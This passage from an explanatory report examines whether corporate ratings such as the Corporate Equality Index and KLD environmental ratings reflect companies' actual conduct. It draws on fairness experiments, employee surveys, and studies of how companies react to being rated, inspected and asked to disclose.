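If companies with diversity policies discriminated less, participants could reasonably give them some benefit of the doubt when the evidence was unclear, as it was in the complaint by the Black employee. But the callback experiment suggests that a line in an advertisement reveals very little about an employer's conduct, and the study of American workplaces by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found that diversity training was among the least effective practices. The participants in the hiring and pay experiments are harder to defend, because they saw the relevant figures and discounted them.

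Good evidence of the company's conduct still affected fairness ratings more than its policy did. In the first experiment, some participants saw that the company had promoted 28% of its White employees and 10% of its minority employees, and others saw that it had promoted 25% of each. Those who saw equal rates rated the company 1.37 points fairer, while the diversity statement added only 0.30. When the groups were analyzed separately, the statement had a statistically clear effect only among participants who saw no promotion figures. But the effect did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment can't establish that seeing promotion figures makes people less influenced by the statement.

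Several of the samples were small, and all the participants were White, most of them men. Kaiser and colleagues had too few women and minority participants to test whether those groups reacted the same way. In *It's fair for us*, Brady, Kaiser and colleagues later found a similar effect among women. When a company offered diversity training, women thought it was fairer and were less supportive of a lawsuit over sexism, even though its hiring decisions had put women at a disadvantage.

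### What this means for people who score companies

None of the participants scored policies for a living, so applying these results to raters is an inference. Experienced analysts may be harder to impress than members of the public, but they may also spend days reading a company's policy before they see a handful of disputed reports about its conduct, which gives the policy more chance to influence them. Stated policies did influence managers with an average of six years' experience of supervising people and, according to Edelman's research on discrimination cases, judges.

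If raters react this way, a scorecard that covers both policy and conduct will overstate how well the two agree. Suppose Birch, the invented company with a good whistleblowing policy and a pile of unread reports, is accused of punishing an engineer for speaking up. A rater who has just given its policy 90 points may treat the accusation as an isolated lapse, but treat the same accusation against Alder, which has a one-page policy, as typical. The conduct marks will then rise and fall with the policy marks, and anyone who compares them will wrongly conclude that good policies go with good conduct. Berg and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern among commercial raters, who tended to give a company good marks in other categories if they had given it good marks in one.

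One remedy is to have different people mark policy and conduct, and to hide the policy marks from those who judge conduct. The rater could also easily test for the problem by giving two groups of analysts the same file on a company's conduct, showing the policy to only one group, and comparing their marks. Having analysts read about conduct first might help too, but Kaiser and colleagues did not vary the order, so their results can't show whether it would.

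They recommend teaching decision-makers about this illusion of fairness and having them look at data, such as the proportions of different groups that a company hires and promotes. They don't suggest that companies abandon diversity policies, which may have other benefits. *Mixed signals* (Dover, Kaiser and Major, 2019), a review of the unintended messages that such policies send, advises organisations to build accountability into them.

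### What an anonymous approach cannot test

A correspondence test covers only the first step in hiring. The employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues might have treated applicants differently at interview, when setting pay or when choosing whom to promote, and a company that is fair to entry-level applicants may be unfair to experienced ones. A job advertisement is also a much weaker document than the policies raters usually score. It may contain a single standard sentence, with no deadline, responsible officer or complaints procedure. Finding that this sentence predicts nothing doesn't show that a detailed policy would predict nothing either. To find out, researchers would have to compare companies' scores on a published rubric with their measured gaps in treatment.

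The test also measures practice more directly than commitment. Calling back equally qualified applicants at the same rate usually costs an employer very little, so it is weak evidence of commitment. Failing to do so gives more reason for doubt, although senior managers may not know what hundreds of local managers are doing. Equal treatment may cost more in industries where staff deal more with the public. Kline and colleagues found larger racial gaps in those industries, which fits the theory that some employers discriminate to please prejudiced customers. An employer there that treated applicants equally might lose sales.

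Researchers can't test many of the practices that scorecards cover by approaching a company anonymously. A researcher can apply for a job at a shop, but she can't pose as an engineer inside a chemical plant and report a falsified safety test. She could ask the company's whistleblowing office how to file a report and time the reply, but inventing an accusation might set off an investigation of innocent people. She also can't stage an industrial accident to see whether managers halt production. For practices like these, employees are best placed to compare a company's policy with its conduct.

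## What employees report at highly scored companies

The Corporate Equality Index, which scores large employers from 0 to 100, is useful to compare with employees' accounts because it has more than twenty years of results and its publisher also surveys workers. The publisher is the Human Rights Campaign Foundation, the charitable arm of an American campaign group for lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer (LGBTQ) people.

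### How the index produces a score

The foundation sends each company a questionnaire. According to the Human Rights Campaign's *Corporate Equality Index* guide to the survey, one person usually gathers information from departments such as personnel, legal and marketing, then submits the answers for the whole company. The foundation's staff advise companies while they fill in the questionnaire, as do members of its business council, who mostly work for large employers. Companies can see a preliminary score before the final one comes out.

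Companies also have to supply documents for each section. According to the Human Rights Campaign Foundation's *Corporate Equality Index 2025* (2025), staff check the wording of these documents and whether they match the companies' answers. Staff also look through court cases, news reports and the tax filings of corporate foundations, and accept verifiable information from individuals. An employee's account can therefore affect a score, but only if the employee contacts the foundation and can support it with evidence. The law firm Winston & Strawn reported in *Human Rights Campaign Releases Its 2021 Corporate Equality Index Survey* that the organisation had introduced a streamlined way for high scorers to recertify, so they may get a lighter check.

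The Human Rights Campaign Foundation has changed the points and thresholds several times. The table compares the rubrics in its *Corporate Equality Index 2022* (2022), the 2025 edition, and its *State of the Workplace for LGBTQ+ Americans and Corporate Equality Index 2026* (2026).

| What earns points | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination policy that names sexual orientation and gender identity | 30 | 5 | 5 |
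| Benefits for partners, families and transgender staff | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Training | 10 (three elements) | 5 (four elements) | 5 (one element) |
| LGBTQ employee group or diversity council | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outreach, such as recruiting, advertising or donations | 15 (three efforts) | 15 (five efforts) | 15 (one effort) |
| Other practices, such as guidelines for gender transitions and rules for suppliers | 5 | 15 | 15 |

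A company can also lose up to 25 points for serious public conduct against LGBTQ people, including proven practices that contradict its own written policies. This deduction is the part of the index closest to measuring conduct. Because it is limited to 25 points, a company that the foundation knew was breaking its own policy could still score 75.

Half the points now go to benefits, where practice usually differs little from policy. An insurance plan either covers a treatment or doesn't, and an employee who is refused can point to the contract. The 2025 edition describes a couple, under changed names, who adopted a child with the help of 16 weeks' parental leave and a payment towards the adoption. The index therefore measures more than wording. But the foundation also tells employers that these benefits cost little, and that most employers report partner benefits added less than 3.5% to their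 total benefits bill. If so, offering them is weak evidence that a company would make a real sacrifice for its LGBTQ staff.

Scores also depend heavily on whether a company answers. The foundation uses public information to rate Fortune 500 companies that have never returned a survey. According to the Human Rights Campaign's *Corporate Equality Index* web page, Fortune 500 companies that took part averaged 86 points and those that didn't averaged 4. Of the non-responders, 77% had a non-discrimination policy covering sexual orientation and gender identity, but the foundation credited none of them with equal partner benefits or transgender health coverage. With more than a hundred large companies in this group, it is unlikely that none offered either benefit. Staff probably couldn't confirm the benefits from public documents and scored the blanks as zero, as the rater did with Alder's unpublished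 record.

### From 13 perfect scores to 842

The first edition of the Human Rights Campaign Foundation's *Corporate Equality Index*, in 2002, gave full marks to 13 of 319 companies. Twenty years later, 842 of 1,271 earned them, and the foundation named all 842 "Best Places to Work for LGBTQ+ Equality". The index was by then saturated. The president's letter in the *Corporate Equality Index 2023-2024* (2023) repeats the 842 figure, but that edition's own count is 545.

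| Edition | All companies with full marks | Fortune 500 companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 13 of 319 (4%) | – |
| 2022 | 842 of 1,271 (66%) | 258 of 379 (68%) |
| 2023–2024 | 545 of 1,384 (39%) | 173 of 378 (46%) |
| 2025 | 765 of 1,449 (53%) | 224 of 376 (60%) |
| 2026 | 534 of 1,450 (37%) | 108 of 131 that submitted a survey (82%) |

The number fell after 2022 because the foundation tightened the rubric. To keep full marks, a company now needed a guide to its LGBTQ health benefits, guidelines for employees who transition at work, more kinds of training and more outreach. The foundation also cut the weight of the non-discrimination policy from 30 points to 5, which made sense because 97% of rated companies already had one and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that federal law forbids this kind of discrimination.

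Companies had known about the new criteria since early 2022, so they had time to prepare. On the criteria page for its *Corporate Equality Index*, the Human Rights Campaign Foundation promises at least two survey cycles' notice of significant changes. By January 2025, more than half of the rated companies had full marks again.

The 2026 edition made the rubric easier, requiring one kind of training instead of four and one kind of outreach instead of five. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *The Corporate Equality Scorecard Nobody Asked for Is Finally in Retreat* that the publisher did this to protect its headline numbers while companies were leaving. The published rubrics confirm the lower thresholds but do not show why the publisher lowered them. The new edition also dropped items that might have caused companies legal or political trouble, such as judging executives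 partly on LGBTQ diversity figures and publicly supporting LGBTQ legislation, so the publisher may have wanted to make taking part safer.

The 37% in the table's last row is a share of 1,450 companies, many of which didn't submit a survey for 2026 and had their earlier results carried forward by the foundation, so it doesn't mean that saturation had eased. Of the Fortune 500 companies that did submit a survey, 82% got full marks, a larger share than in any other edition in the table. A reader choosing between those companies would have learned very little from the score.

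### What it means when a company leaves

Activists who oppose corporate diversity programmes began pressing companies to leave the index in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that most companies that had recently announced changes to their diversity programmes had agreed to stop taking part. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to discourage such programmes through means including investigations and lawsuits. Fox News' *Big business pulls back from LGBTQ corporate rankings* cites a count by the group 1792 of at least 26 companies that had publicly retreated from the index, including Walmart, Lowe's, McDonald's and Target. Many more left without an announcement. The number of Fortune 500 companies that submitted a survey fell 65%, from 377 for the 2025 edition to 131 for 2026.

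Full marks did not reliably predict which companies would keep participating. McDonald's and Target both had 100 points in the 2025 edition. Only 131 Fortune 500 companies submitted a survey for 2026, so at least 93 of the 224 that had full marks a year earlier had either stopped submitting or fallen off the Fortune 500 list. Top scorers may still have been more likely to stay than companies with lower scores, so a fair test would also need the departure rate among the lower scorers.

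These departures are informative because taking part had become riskier. While support for LGBTQ staff was popular, a company gained goodwill by submitting a survey and risked little, so even uncommitted companies had reason to do it, like the adopters under strong outside pressure in the earlier Bayes example. From 2024, a company that took part risked a boycott, a lawsuit or a federal investigation, so staying was better evidence of commitment than joining had been.

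It is less clear what staying or leaving shows about a company's commitment. Suppose one company stops submitting surveys but keeps its health coverage, partner benefits and ban on discrimination. Its LGBTQ employees have the same protections as before, and the company has shown only that it won't accept losses to be seen supporting them. Another company might submit a survey every year while its managers ignore complaints. A company that depends on federal contracts also has far more to lose by staying than one that sells only to consumers.

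Withdrawing from a scorecard can harm employees even when the company's internal rules stay the same. A company that no longer reports its policies can weaken them with less chance that anyone will notice. Job applicants also lose a source of information about the benefits they would get.

The foundation maintains that the fall in submissions doesn't indicate a retreat from inclusive policies, and reports that the companies that submitted surveys had kept or extended every practice the index measures. But companies that had cut their policies were probably the most likely to stop submitting, and the lower thresholds made it easier for the rest to show progress. In the foundation's figures, the share of all Fortune 500 companies with a non-discrimination policy naming sexual orientation and gender identity fell from 95% to 93%, a small change that may partly reflect turnover in the list.

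The 2026 edition carries over some scores from a company's last survey, adjusts them for anything the company has announced since, and labels them "unverified". A company could therefore drop a policy quietly and keep its points. A company also loses no points for a general statement about reducing diversity work unless the statement affects a practice that the rubric scores. The average for Fortune 500 companies with ratings based on surveys was 88 in both 2025 and 2026, but at least 245 of the 376 ratings in 2026 came from earlier surveys, so the average could hardly have changed much.

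HR Brew's *Human Rights Campaign's Equality Index sees a 65% decline in Fortune 500* (2026) described the results as a sign of sustained commitment among the companies that took part, and mentioned that 97% had an LGBTQ employee group or a diversity council. But that percentage covers all 1,450 rated companies, including those that had submitted nothing that year. In its 2026 totals, the foundation counted 1,180 companies that had given money or gifts to an LGBTQ organisation, which is enough to meet the new outreach standard, but only 1,121 that met it. Perhaps it judged the carried-over companies by the older, stricter rule.

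### What workers say

The Human Rights Campaign Foundation also surveyed workers directly for *A Workplace Divided*, questioning 804 LGBTQ workers and 811 others in February and March 2018. It used a probability sample, which means the researchers chose whom to approach at random. This avoids one weakness of surveys that anyone can join, which tend to attract people with strong views.

Forty-six per cent of the LGBTQ workers were not open about their identity at work, compared with more than 50% in each of the foundation's two earlier studies, the first of which was in 2008. One in ten had heard their own supervisor make negative comments about LGBTQ people, the same proportion as in 2008. Twenty per cent felt that an employer had passed them over for opportunities because they were LGBTQ.

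The survey's most useful findings on the gap between policy and practice concern enforcement. Forty-five per cent of the LGBTQ workers agreed that enforcement of the non-discrimination policy depended on their supervisor's own feelings about LGBTQ people. The main reasons they gave for not reporting negative comments were that nothing would happen and that they might damage their relationships with colleagues. If staff don't report problems, the foundation is unlikely to learn of them and will seldom apply its deduction for practices that contradict a written policy.

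At the time of the survey, 609 companies had top ratings on the index. But the survey results cover workers across the country and don't compare those at highly scored companies with those elsewhere. The share who hid their identity, 46% overall, could be much lower at top-scoring companies, or no different. The 804 LGBTQ respondents might also have been too few to show a difference. If 80 of them had worked for top-scoring companies, the share would have had to differ by about 16 percentage points between the two groups for the usual 80% chance of detecting it.

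A later survey comes closer to comparing employers. According to the 2026 edition of the index, 39% of workers surveyed in 2025 said their employer had cut, renamed or ended at least one diversity practice in the past year. Of these workers, 54.2% reported stigma or bias at work, compared with 24.9% of those whose employer had kept its practices. The foundation concludes that cutting these practices affects how safe people feel.

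That may be true, but the workers reported both the programme cuts and the bad experiences. Workers who have had a bad experience are probably more likely to notice or remember a cancelled training course. Some employers may also have cut their programmes because the atmosphere was already hostile. And the survey groups employers by workers' answers, not by index scores, so it doesn't test the index. The foundation could test it by asking respondents where they work and matching the answers to its own ratings.

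Johnson, a master's student at the University of Texas at Austin, interviewed seven employees, five of them LGBTQ, at companies with full marks. She asked what inclusion meant to them and how their companies showed it. One mentioned gender-neutral bathrooms, another adoption and surrogacy benefits, and a third a chief executive's speech telling staff to move from tolerance to acceptance. Because the answers varied so much, she concluded that the index does not measure inclusion.

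Seven interviews can't support that conclusion. Even if Johnson had picked the five LGBTQ interviewees at random and all of them had been happy at work, up to 45% of LGBTQ staff at top-scoring companies could plausibly have been unhappy. At that rate, five random picks would all be happy about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). She also interviewed nobody at a low-scoring company, and experiences could vary widely among companies with full marks yet still be better there on average. Her other argument, which doesn't depend on the interviews, is that the foundation gets its information from companies and so has no direct way of knowing whether employees feel included. She overstates this a little, since the foundation also checks news reports and court cases, but neither would show how most employees feel.

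### Advertised values and employees' opinion of managers

In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), the economists Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales made a larger comparison between what companies claim and what their employees think. They collected the values that large American companies advertised on their websites, such as integrity and innovation, and found no apparent relation between advertising these values and a company's performance. They also used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which asks employees, among other things, whether managers are honest and whether their actions match their words. Companies performed better when their employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical.

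The likely reason is that most large companies advertise much the same values, which are easy to put on a website. Employees have watched their managers make decisions, and employees' opinions vary between companies. Those opinions and performance may affect each other, because people may think better of managers whose company is doing well and paying bonuses. Companies also volunteer for the institute's survey, so those with the unhappiest staff are probably missing, and financial performance is not the same thing as commitment. But the study suggests that employees know something about a company's integrity that can't be learned from its own statements.

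The Human Rights Campaign Foundation reports that its scores, unlike advertised values, are correlated with better performance. In research with Whistle Stop Capital, it found average revenue growth of 12.31% over fifteen years at the highest-scoring companies and 5.23% at the lowest-scoring ones. The two findings are compatible, since providing an insurance plan costs a company more than advertising a value. But successful companies can also more easily afford good benefits and the staff time to fill in a long questionnaire. The foundation replies that lower-scoring companies were ahead between 2004 and 2007 and fell behind only after the financial crisis. This is evidence against the high scorers having always been more successful, but differences in industry could still explain the gap, for example if the high scorers include many technology companies.

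### How far to trust employees' accounts

Employees' accounts also have a disclosure bias, because frightened people are less likely to answer a survey and are more common where conditions are worse. Suppose two companies each have 100 LGBTQ employees, and 60 are comfortable at work at the first company but only 40 at the second. Half of the comfortable employees at each company answer a survey. A fifth of the uncomfortable employees answer at the first company, but only a tenth do at the second, where people are more frightened. The survey would then show 79% of respondents comfortable at the first company and 77% at the second.

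| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who are comfortable | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Survey respondents who are comfortable | 30 of 38 (79%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |

The survey makes both companies look better than they are and nearly hides the difference between them. A researcher who compared these results with index scores could wrongly conclude that the scores were unrelated to employees' experience.

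LGBTQ workers have reason to fear reprisal. In the 2018 survey, 13% thought they would be fired because their workplace was unwelcoming. Anonymity protects them less in a small office, where a manager may be able to identify the only gay respondent. A survey run by an outside body that never shows the employer results for small groups would probably get franker answers. Employees can also review their employer online without going through a manager, but these reviewers are self-selected, and someone who has just resigned in anger may be more likely to post than someone who is mildly content.

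Conditions can also vary between sites of the same company, particularly if enforcement depends on the supervisor. Employees at one site share a manager, so their answers tend to resemble each other, and each additional person there adds less information than someone at a different site would. Survey researchers calculate how many independent answers a sample is worth:

effective sample = number of respondents / (1 + (respondents per site − 1) × ρ)

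Here ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between sites. If ρ is 0.1, 200 respondents at four sites, 50 at each, provide about as much information as 34 independent respondents. Spreading the same 200 over a hundred sites, two at each, raises that to about 182. Kline and colleagues spread their fictitious job applications over many counties for a similar reason.

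Some companies may already have better evidence than the index or a national survey provides. The index gives five points to employers that let staff identify themselves as LGBTQ in anonymous surveys, in personnel records or on forms for board members. A company that includes this option in a regular staff survey can compare how its LGBTQ employees and their colleagues answer questions about fairness and safety. Those answers do not affect the company's score. The foundation could request the results, though companies with bad results would have a reason to withhold them.

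### What the index claims to measure

The best defence of the index is that it sets a minimum standard. LGBTQ workers can use it to see which protections and benefits to expect, but not to predict how their colleagues will treat them. The 2022, 2023 and 2025 editions all state that the index "cannot provide a holistic assessment" of workplace cultures and individual experiences, and the 2026 edition acknowledges that policy does not equal practice. The insurance results support this defence. In 2002 no rated company offered transgender-inclusive health insurance, and in the 2026 edition 1,321 of 1,450 did, though some of those results are unverified. A worker who needs that coverage benefits from it even if her manager is unfriendly.

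But the foundation has often claimed more. It called companies with full marks "Best Places to Work" until the 2023–2024 edition, when it introduced the "Equality 100 Award", a name closer to what the rubric covers. Even so, the 2025 and 2026 editions present the index as a way to identify workplaces where LGBTQ people "can feel safe, valued, and supported". A worker could reasonably take that as a statement about how people will treat her.

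The foundation also describes scores as evidence of commitment. In the 2022 edition, it credited seven companies that had earned full marks every year with "20-year unwavering commitment" to fair treatment and openness. In the next edition, it took the record number of companies scoring 90 or more as a sign that leading employers were serious about inclusion. Many readers seem to agree. According to figures on the foundation's website, over 90% of LGBTQ adults think that a score of 100 indicates at least some support for their community. The 2026 rubric requires a company to demonstrate "a sustained and accountable commitment to diversity and cultural competency" to earn the five points for training, but a single course for new employees that explains the non-discrimination policy with practical examples is enough.

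## How being scored and inspected changes what companies do

A company may behave differently because it knows an outside body is scoring it, an effect social scientists call reactivity. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied it at American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they used interviews with law school staff to identify two mechanisms of reactivity.

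A ranking can become a self-fulfilling prophecy when people act on it in ways that help it come true. Applicants with high test scores tend to choose the higher-ranked of two similar schools, which raises that school's typical test score and helps its rank the following year. The magazine that ranks the schools also asks lawyers and academics about their reputations, and someone who knows little about a school may fall back on its last rank. Company scores could work the same way. Job seekers in the Zippia experiment clicked more on employers with high diversity scores. If those clicks made the applicant pool more diverse, the scores would become more accurate because job seekers had acted on them.

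The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into a single quantity. A ranking puts a law school that trains public defenders on the same scale as one that trains corporate lawyers, and a gap of a point or two starts to look like a real difference. Deans then have a reason to spend money on whatever the ranking measures. Schools worked out which components of the ranking they could control and set target numbers for the test scores and grades of the students they admitted. Some moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes whose test scores the magazine didn't count, or gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs so they would count as employed.

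Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. A score often works at first because it shares a cause with what it is supposed to measure. Managers who care about safety may both investigate reports carefully and write clear policies, so a clear policy is some evidence of careful investigation. If the score brings rewards, managers who don't care about safety have a reason to write clear policies too.

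Suppose half of the variation in a policy score comes from how much managers care and half from accidents of drafting. The correlation between the score and how much managers care is then 0.71 (the square root of a half). Now suppose some companies, for reasons unrelated to safety, hire consultants to raise their scores, and this adds twice as much variation as the score had before. How much managers care now accounts for only a sixth of the variation, and the correlation falls to 0.41, even though managers care as much as they did before.

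### Improvement, paperwork and refusal

A company with a poor score can improve its practice, improve its paperwork, or stop taking part. In the invented example below, a scorecard rates four companies on whistleblowing. Its first scores happen to match the share of reports each company investigates.

| | First year | If all improve their paperwork | If all improve their practice | If the two lowest scorers leave |
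|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 80, 60 |
| Average published score | 50 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Reports investigated | 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% |
| Average share investigated | 50% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The average score rises in every case, but employees are better off only if practice improves. The second and third columns contain identical scores, so a rater who sees only the scores can't tell whether practice improved or only the paperwork did. In both columns the scorecard is saturated and no longer distinguishes between companies. This is harmless if practice has improved, because the companies really are alike. But if only the paperwork has improved, an engineer choosing an employer can no longer use the scores to avoid the company that ignores four reports in five.

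A company that has always investigated reports promptly may improve its paperwork honestly by writing down what it does, as Alder could, and its score would then become more accurate. To distinguish this from a consultant's rewrite, a rater could also score a few related items that it hadn't announced. If scores on the published items rise by 30 points and scores on the unannounced ones stay the same, the company has probably tailored its policy to the rubric.

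A rater that penalises broken promises can also prompt a company to promise less, as some AI developers have done by weakening earlier safety pledges. The company's policy then matches its practice more closely, even though its practice has not improved.

When companies refuse to take part, a scorecard covers only those that remain. If the worst performers leave, as in the table, the remaining scores are still accurate, but their average does not describe the whole industry. Companies may also leave for reasons unrelated to their practice. Political and legal pressure seems to explain many of the withdrawals from the Corporate Equality Index.

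### Companies that cut pollution after a poor rating

To find out whether a rating leads to real improvement, a researcher needs to know what the company would have done without it. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used an expansion in coverage by KLD, the rating firm whose environmental strengths and concerns appeared earlier. Many companies received their first rating because of the expansion, without having done anything to prompt it. This let the researchers compare the companies' toxic emissions before and after the rating, and compare the changes with those at other companies, in a sample of nearly 600.

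They expected poor ratings to have the most effect, because a poorly rated company may lose investors who avoid polluters, while a well-rated one has little to repair. They also expected a stronger response from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving.

The results fitted these expectations. Companies that received poor first ratings later improved their emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The improvement came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries, where a bad environmental reputation can cause trouble with officials, and from companies that still had inexpensive ways to cut pollution.

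These conditions limit what we can infer about commitment from the improvement. The ratings seem to have worked best where companies had to sacrifice the least. A manager who stops a leak because the repair is cheap and a regulator is watching has reduced pollution, and people living near the plant benefit whatever his motives. But he has not shown that he would do the same at a large cost.

KLD's environmental concerns also covered conduct such as substantial emissions, so a company that wanted a concern removed had a reason to emit less, whereas a company that wants a better mark for its written policy can just edit the policy. Chatterji and Toffel's result is therefore better evidence about scorecards that rate conduct than about those that rate documents. Even emissions figures are an imperfect measure of conduct, since American factories report their own releases to the government and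 a company can lower its total by selling a dirty plant.

#### Could the companies have improved anyway?

Companies with very bad results one year tend to have less extreme results the next, because part of any extreme result is bad luck. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose companies' emissions correlate at 0.8 from one year to the next. Companies two standard deviations above the average this year will average only 1.6 above it next year (0.8 × 2), even if nobody changes anything. A rater that criticised them this year could mistake the fall for its own influence.

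Chatterji and Toffel argue against this explanation by citing the earlier research in which Chatterji and colleagues found that companies with more KLD concerns polluted slightly more in later years. If KLD had mostly criticised companies having an unusually bad year, its concerns should have done little to predict later pollution. KLD therefore seems to have identified lasting problems.

This makes regression to the mean less likely to be the full explanation but doesn't rule it out. A persistent polluter can also have an unusually bad year just before its first rating. If its emissions then fall from 300 tonnes to 200, it has improved by a third but still emits twice as much as a company that emits 100. So KLD's concerns could predict high pollution even if the companies that received them improved. The most direct check is to compare poorly rated companies with unrated ones whose emissions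 were equally high and had been rising or falling at the same rate.

Unrated companies may also respond to ratings. If KLD criticises three chemical companies, a fourth may cut its pollution before KLD rates it. In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, Sharkey and Bromley (2015) examined whether a company's pollution was related both to its own rating and to the share of its peers that KLD rated. If rated peers lead an unrated company to cut its emissions, comparing rated and unrated companies will underestimate the effect of the ratings. Suppose rated companies cut emissions by 10% and unrated ones by 4%, and none would have cut anything without the ratings. The comparison would show an effect of only 6 percentage points, although the ratings reduced rated companies' emissions by 10%.

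#### Praise that led companies to do less

Favourable ratings may have led companies to do less of what they were praised for. BYU Marriott (2022), the business school of Brigham Young University, reported research by two of its professors on 379 companies in the 1990s. Companies cut their charitable giving by about 25% immediately after KLD gave them high marks for philanthropy. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the rating and the values of the time, when corporate philanthropy was more controversial. Investors who thought profits belonged to shareholders might have read a high mark as a sign that managers were giving away shareholders' money. In their own summary, *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), the researchers describe the result as contrary to expectations.

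Regression to the mean could also produce a fall like this, since a company may earn the mark in an unusually generous year. The relevant comparison is with companies that gave as much but received no praise. If the explanation is right, though, the effect of a score depends on who reads it, as companies on the Corporate Equality Index found when taking part became risky.

### Factories that promised to police themselves

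Inspection puts more direct pressure on a company than a published score, because an inspector can enter the building and a regulator can impose a fine. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied how inspection affects companies' promises by following American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had joined an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme that reduces penalties for companies that look for, report and correct their own violations. A facility that joined had in effect promised to police itself, and Short and Toffel looked at whether its compliance then improved.

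Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. A plant manager who expects an inspector has a reason to find a broken valve before the inspector does. He also has less reason to worry about spending money on repairs if his competitors are under the same pressure to make them.

Facilities that joined under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to follow through than those that joined without one. This fits the earlier account of how outside pressure weakens a signal, since some of the facilities that joined freely had probably already decided to improve. Short and Toffel's results therefore support frequent inspection more than they support using threats to extract promises.

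Facilities with poor past compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Some may have lacked the equipment or trained staff, and others may never have meant to change. In either case, a rater who judged facilities only by their promises would overrate those with repeated violations compared with those with clean records. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on an organisation's own motives but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

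When a company keeps a promise, regulators may relax the inspections that helped to enforce it. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) quotes a related paper by Toffel and Short, who found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events resulting in toxic pollution, and that regulators then reduced their scrutiny of them. The evidence for both effects was strong among facilities with clean records and absent among those with more troubled histories. So promises from the worst offenders don't seem to have fooled regulators. Sending inspectors elsewhere makes sense if the clean facilities would behave well anyway, but if they behave well partly because they expect inspections, fewer visits could eventually undo the improvement.

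Facilities chose whether to join, so the studies can't fully separate the effect of the promise from existing differences between the facilities that made it and those that didn't. This matters less to a rater, who mainly needs to know which promises companies keep. Predicting whether pollution would fall if another company were persuaded to make the promise requires stronger evidence.

Published scorecards usually have no equivalent of an EPA inspector. If companies keep such promises because they are closely inspected, adding a commitment to a scorecard's criteria may lead many more companies to make it without much change in what they do.

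### What companies choose to reveal

Companies can mislead a rater using only accurate figures. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied companies that reveal their milder environmental impacts and leave out the serious ones. They treat this selective disclosure as a form of greenwashing. Their data covered 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007, when environmental reporting was spreading quickly.

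The measure relies on Trucost's estimates of the damage each company causes:

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of environmental damage those indicators cover

Marquis and Toffel's earlier manuscript gives the example of a railway company that produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the damage, and the other five, which might include ammonia and methane, cause the rest. The company's selective disclosure is the difference between the two percentages, 0.30 (0.81 − 0.51). A steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions would get a negative figure, because it has disclosed few indicators but included the most damaging one.

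The railway would score 81 points on a scorecard that counts disclosed items and 51 on one that weights them by damage. A rubric for written policy can have the same weakness if it counts every criterion equally. A company could meet 22 of 27 criteria by writing down definitions, contact details and statements of principle, while omitting the five that would stop managers from doing something profitable.

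The formula cannot distinguish a company that discloses nothing from one that discloses everything. Both score zero, because neither has favoured its milder impacts in what it disclosed. The researchers repeated their analysis without the companies that had disclosed nothing and got nearly identical results.

#### Who discloses selectively

Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to international norms of openness. This supports the theory that the worst polluters should be the least selective, because activists and journalists watch them most closely and getting caught would damage their reputations. A competing theory is that they should be the most selective because they have the most to hide.

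The researchers measured scrutiny indirectly, using features of the country where each company had its headquarters, including the number of environmental organisations per million people, the strength of civil liberties and political rights, and an index of the country's ties to the rest of the world. A factory owner in a country where people can protest and newspapers can criticise companies has more reason to expect exposure. But these countries may also differ in other ways, such as how well officials enforce environmental law.

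Part of the result may also come from how Trucost's data work. In some of the most damaging industries, such as steel and cement, greenhouse gases cause most of the harm. A company there can reveal most of its damage by publishing one familiar figure, its greenhouse gas emissions, while a company with many smaller impacts would have to publish a long list. The researchers adjusted for broad industry groups, which should reduce this problem, but companies within one group can still pollute in different ways.

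The finding seems to conflict with *Corporate Reporting on Corruption*, in which companies at greater risk of corruption reported less about it. The reason may be that outsiders can check emissions more easily than corruption. Anyone who knows how much steel a mill makes can roughly estimate its emissions, so leaving them out of a report is conspicuous, but nobody can estimate a company's bribes from its sales. Scrutiny may therefore do less to make disclosure honest on subjects where only the company has good information, and many written policies cover subjects of this kind.

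In a blog post about the research, Marquis (2016) suggests that disclosure programmes could tailor their requirements to companies' institutional settings, which would be cheaper than treating all companies alike. A rater could follow this advice by checking companies more thoroughly where activists and the press are weak. It would also have to tell readers about the tougher checks, because companies that face them may score lower for that reason alone.

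### Good levers and good measures

Campaigners want a scorecard to push companies to behave better, while investors and job seekers who use it to choose between companies need it to measure them accurately. Research by Chatterji and Toffel suggests that KLD's environmental ratings were better at the first task than the second. Poor ratings prompted companies to cut pollution, but the ratings barely improved predictions of later emissions.

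Transparency International's confidential ratings of anti-corruption disclosures predicted later conduct to some extent, probably partly because they were confidential. But companies could not lose customers or investors over low ratings that nobody published, so confidentiality also removed most of the ratings' power to change behaviour.

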